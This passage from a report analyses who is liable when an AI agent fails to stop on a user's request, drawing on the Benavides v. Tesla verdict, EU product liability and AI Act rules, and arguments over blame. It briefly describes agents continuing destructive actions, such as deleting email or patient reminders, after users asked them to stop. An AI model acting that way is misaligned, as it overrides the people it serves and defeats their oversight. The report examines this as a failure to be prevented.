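In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing these by 0.33 gives the approximate total before the jury's percentages were applied:

$$\frac{19.5 + 23.1}{0.33} = \frac{42.6}{0.33} \approx 129 \text{ million dollars}$$

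| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compensation (calculated) | $59.1 million | $70.0 million | $129.1 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Remaining 67% | $39.6 million | $46.9 million | $86.5 million |

The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish misconduct instead of compensating for a loss, bringing Tesla's total to $242.6 million. The $329 million in early headlines, such as those in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, is the punitive damages plus all the compensation, including McGee's share. Tesla does not owe that share, and McGee had settled with the victims before the trial.

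In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby group, argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. But a smaller share of the blame doesn't rule out punishment, because a company could contribute less than the driver to one crash and still have acted recklessly towards thousands of customers. Tesla separately disputes that the evidence showed recklessness.

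The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment. If it upholds Tesla's liability, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They must mean Tesla's share of the compensation, because three times the full amount would be $387 million, more than the jury awarded. Three times Tesla's share would be $127.8 million, bringing the total Tesla owes to $170.4 million.

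The victims were bystanders, which probably also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury found Tesla blameless in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to use Autopilot, and an instruction to the driver could not protect them if he ignored it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

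The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Older products remain under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes an agent can bring it under the new ones. This could matter for agents already in use, because their makers update them often.

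A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. For example, a voice agent made for patients with speech difficulties should not rely on fluent speech.

The directive's introductory notes, or recitals, explain how to interpret this test. They appear in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text prepared for signature. Three of them bear directly on user protocols:

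- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes that a machine's user makes through lack of concentration.
- The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever a particular user expected.

A harness maker would therefore struggle to defend the clinic's agent by pointing to a help page about stop phrases, because people predictably say "please" and the page would not change that.

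The maker would not usually escape liability by being unaware of the assumption either. The directive excuses a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, but not one that the maker failed to look for. Even so, a later improvement does not by itself prove that the old version was defective, so OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases would not settle whether the shorter one was.

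### Whose mistake reduces the payment?

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault may reduce it, even to zero. One example in the recitals is a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

The receptionist's mistake would therefore not reduce what the maker of a defective harness owed the patient. If she had instead been using the agent for her own medication and had ignored a clear warning, a court could reduce her compensation.

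If a court had found Autopilot defective under the directive in a case like *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation, or $129.1 million on the Florida jury's figures, even though McGee was also at fault. National law might have let Tesla recover some of that from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The rules also help claimants who can't explain how a system works. A claimant with a plausible case can ask for relevant evidence, which could include logs of when a message arrived and when the model received it. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise. Outsiders still don't know whether Yue's agent ever received her messages, so such records could decide a case.

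Several companies can be liable for the same damage. A model developer could be liable for a defective model, and a company that built that model into an agent could be liable for the whole product. The clinic would not normally count as a manufacturer just because it used the agent, but it could if it put its own name on the product or developed the agent for its own use.

### Lost email and free software

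The directive covers death, injury and property damage, including the destruction of data, but only for individuals. It excludes data that someone uses professionally, even if they also use it privately, so it might not cover Yue's inbox if she used it partly for work. She might also have no material loss to claim if she could restore the messages for free.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. The supply is generally commercial if they charge for the software, or if they require personal data in return and use it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Publishing code for anyone to download does not, on its own, make the supply commercial.

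If a company builds a free harness into a paid product, the company can be liable for the harness's defects even though the volunteers who wrote it are not. Someone who downloads the same harness and sets it up alone may have no claim against anyone for the same defect. OpenClaw's code is open source, so whether one of its users has a claim could depend on who supplied the copy and how.

Contracts can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive, so a box that users tick to accept "all risks from autonomous actions" would not protect the manufacturer.

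### What the AI Act adds

The product liability rules apply after someone suffers harm. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties before any harm occurs, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to assess the risks of such misuse. The provider must first reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the ones it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. ISO 12100 sets out a similar order.

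Under Article 13, instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Failing to document a stop phrase would be hard to reconcile with this duty if the omission could lead to such harm.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar control. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinic subject to these rules could not leave an untrained receptionist to oversee the agent.

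None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act containing these duties.

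Most email and coding agents will probably not count as high-risk. An agent that gives medical advice after an operation might, depending on its purpose and whether it is part of a regulated medical device. For systems that fall under the Act, breaking a mandatory safety requirement could also support a product liability claim, because courts presume a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

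### No ruling yet on agents

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who is liable when a language-model agent causes harm because its user broke an unstated protocol. *Benavides* concerned a car, and its reasoning applies to agents only by analogy. No court has applied the new EU directive either, because no products it covers have reached the market yet.

A closer case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the company's chatbot to go ahead. The judge did not decide who was at fault, and the chatbot did not use tools to carry out tasks.

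Several questions about agents remain open in the United States:

- Will courts treat an agent that runs on a company's servers as a product or as a service?
- Does "please stop" withdraw permission for an agent to act if the harness never delivers the message?
- Is a page of online documentation an adequate warning if the user has no reason to open it?
- If a model obeys a sentence on one occasion and misreads it on another, what safety can an ordinary user expect?

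A model developer may be able to answer the last question only with a failure rate, and a court would then have to decide what rate is acceptable for the task.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame a human operator for failures the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

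One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, but it did not show whether the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Their mistake contributed to the accident, but the display lacked information they needed.

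Elish's idea helps explain why "the user should have said stop" can sound convincing. The user is the most visible person in the chat log, while the engineer who wrote the list of stop phrases doesn't appear. Users may also blame themselves, as Yue did.

But not every blamed operator is in a moral crumple zone. The Tyler operator fits the description well because she could not have known about the eight-second rule. McGee fits it less well because he could have looked at the road. To apply the idea fairly, investigators need to establish how much the operator knew and controlled.

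In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One drove, and the other could override the first. Either could be a person or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. In these stories, when a person and a machine shared control, participants blamed the machine less.

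The stopping failures in this report often have this second pattern, in which an agent does something harmful and its user fails to stop it correctly. If people judge agents as they judged the cars, they will tend to excuse the agent. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggested that governments might need to set safety standards directly.

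The *Benavides* verdict only partly supports this worry. The jury assigned most of the fault to the human, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment. One verdict can't test a general tendency, and the jurors heard two weeks of evidence about Tesla's conduct, whereas the participants in the experiments read short stories. People may also think of agents, unlike cars, as assistants who ought to understand "please stop".

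### Three arguments about who should pay

The clinic accident could have happened in three ways. In the first, the harness maker never published the rule that "stop" must be the whole message. In the second, the rule is on a help page that the receptionist never saw. In the third, a notice beside the input box reads, "Messages wait until the agent finishes. Press Stop now or patients may lose reminders they need." The button works, but the receptionist ignores the notice and types a message.

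A user can accept a risk only if she knows about it. A receptionist may know that agents make mistakes without knowing that her usual way of objecting won't work. The argument that she accepted the risk respects people's freedom to use imperfect tools and gives them a reason to be careful. But it fails if the rule was unpublished, and it is weak if the rule was on a help page she had no good reason to check.

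The case for blaming the user is much stronger if she was shown the notice, which states the danger and offers an easy way to avoid it. She might still have missed it, because the screen displays 50 notices a day. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, so a user who fails to act on a warning is not always unusually careless. In any version of the case, she can accept a risk only for herself, and the patient did not accept any.

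**The designer could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.** In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party able to avoid an accident at the lowest cost should pay for it, so that it has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose 50,000 people use the harness, and accepting more stop phrases and adding a button would cost its maker $40,000. Teaching each user the exact phrase would take five minutes, which at $30 an hour costs $2.50 a person, or $125,000 in total. Some users would still forget it in an emergency. On these invented figures, the maker should fix the harness.

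This argument is strong for the unpublished rule and the help page. It can still apply to the ignored notice if another easy change, such as pausing whenever a message arrives, would have prevented the accident. But designers' liability has to have a limit, because they can't prevent every careless act, and making them pay for all of them would turn product liability into insurance.

Anyone who holds the designer responsible also has to identify the right designer. If the harness never delivered "please stop", a better model would not have helped, so the harness maker is responsible for the fix. If the model received the message and kept deleting, its developer may have been better placed to prevent the harm, though the harness maker might still have been able to block the deletions without relying on the model.

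The clinic, as the deployer, chose to use an agent on reminders that patients depend on. It could have tested how to stop the agent, trained its staff, and kept a copy of the reminders. The harness maker may not have known that anyone used its product in healthcare. If a daily backup would have cost the clinic $200 a year, the clinic might have been able to prevent this particular harm more cheaply than anyone else.

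This is a good argument when a rule is on a help page, because the clinic could have read it and told its staff. It is weaker when the rule is unpublished, because a small clinic can't examine a harness as its maker can. Even then, a simple test might have shown that "please stop" didn't work. The argument also adds little when the deployer and the user are the same person, as with Yue.

| Argument | Rule never published | Rule on an unseen help page | Clear notice ignored |
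|---|---|---|---|
| The user accepted the risk | Fails | Weak | Strong for the user's own loss, but not the patient's |
| The designer could prevent the harm most cheaply | Strong | Strong | Depends on whether another cheap fix would have worked |
| The deployer chose the setting | Moderate, if a simple test would have revealed the problem | Strong, because the clinic could have trained its staff | Moderate, if a backup would have limited the harm |

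On these arguments, the harness maker should bear most of the responsibility if the rule was unpublished, and share it with the clinic if the rule was on a help page. The receptionist deserves some blame only if she ignored a clear notice that she had a fair chance to read and follow. As her employer, the clinic would normally have to pay for her mistake at work, which gives it another reason to train her.

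Dividing the blame fairly between these parties does not guarantee that the patient gets paid. If each party owes only its own share, as in the *Benavides* award, the patient loses the share of any party that has no money. Under the EU directive, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker of a defective harness, and the maker then has to pursue anyone else who should contribute.
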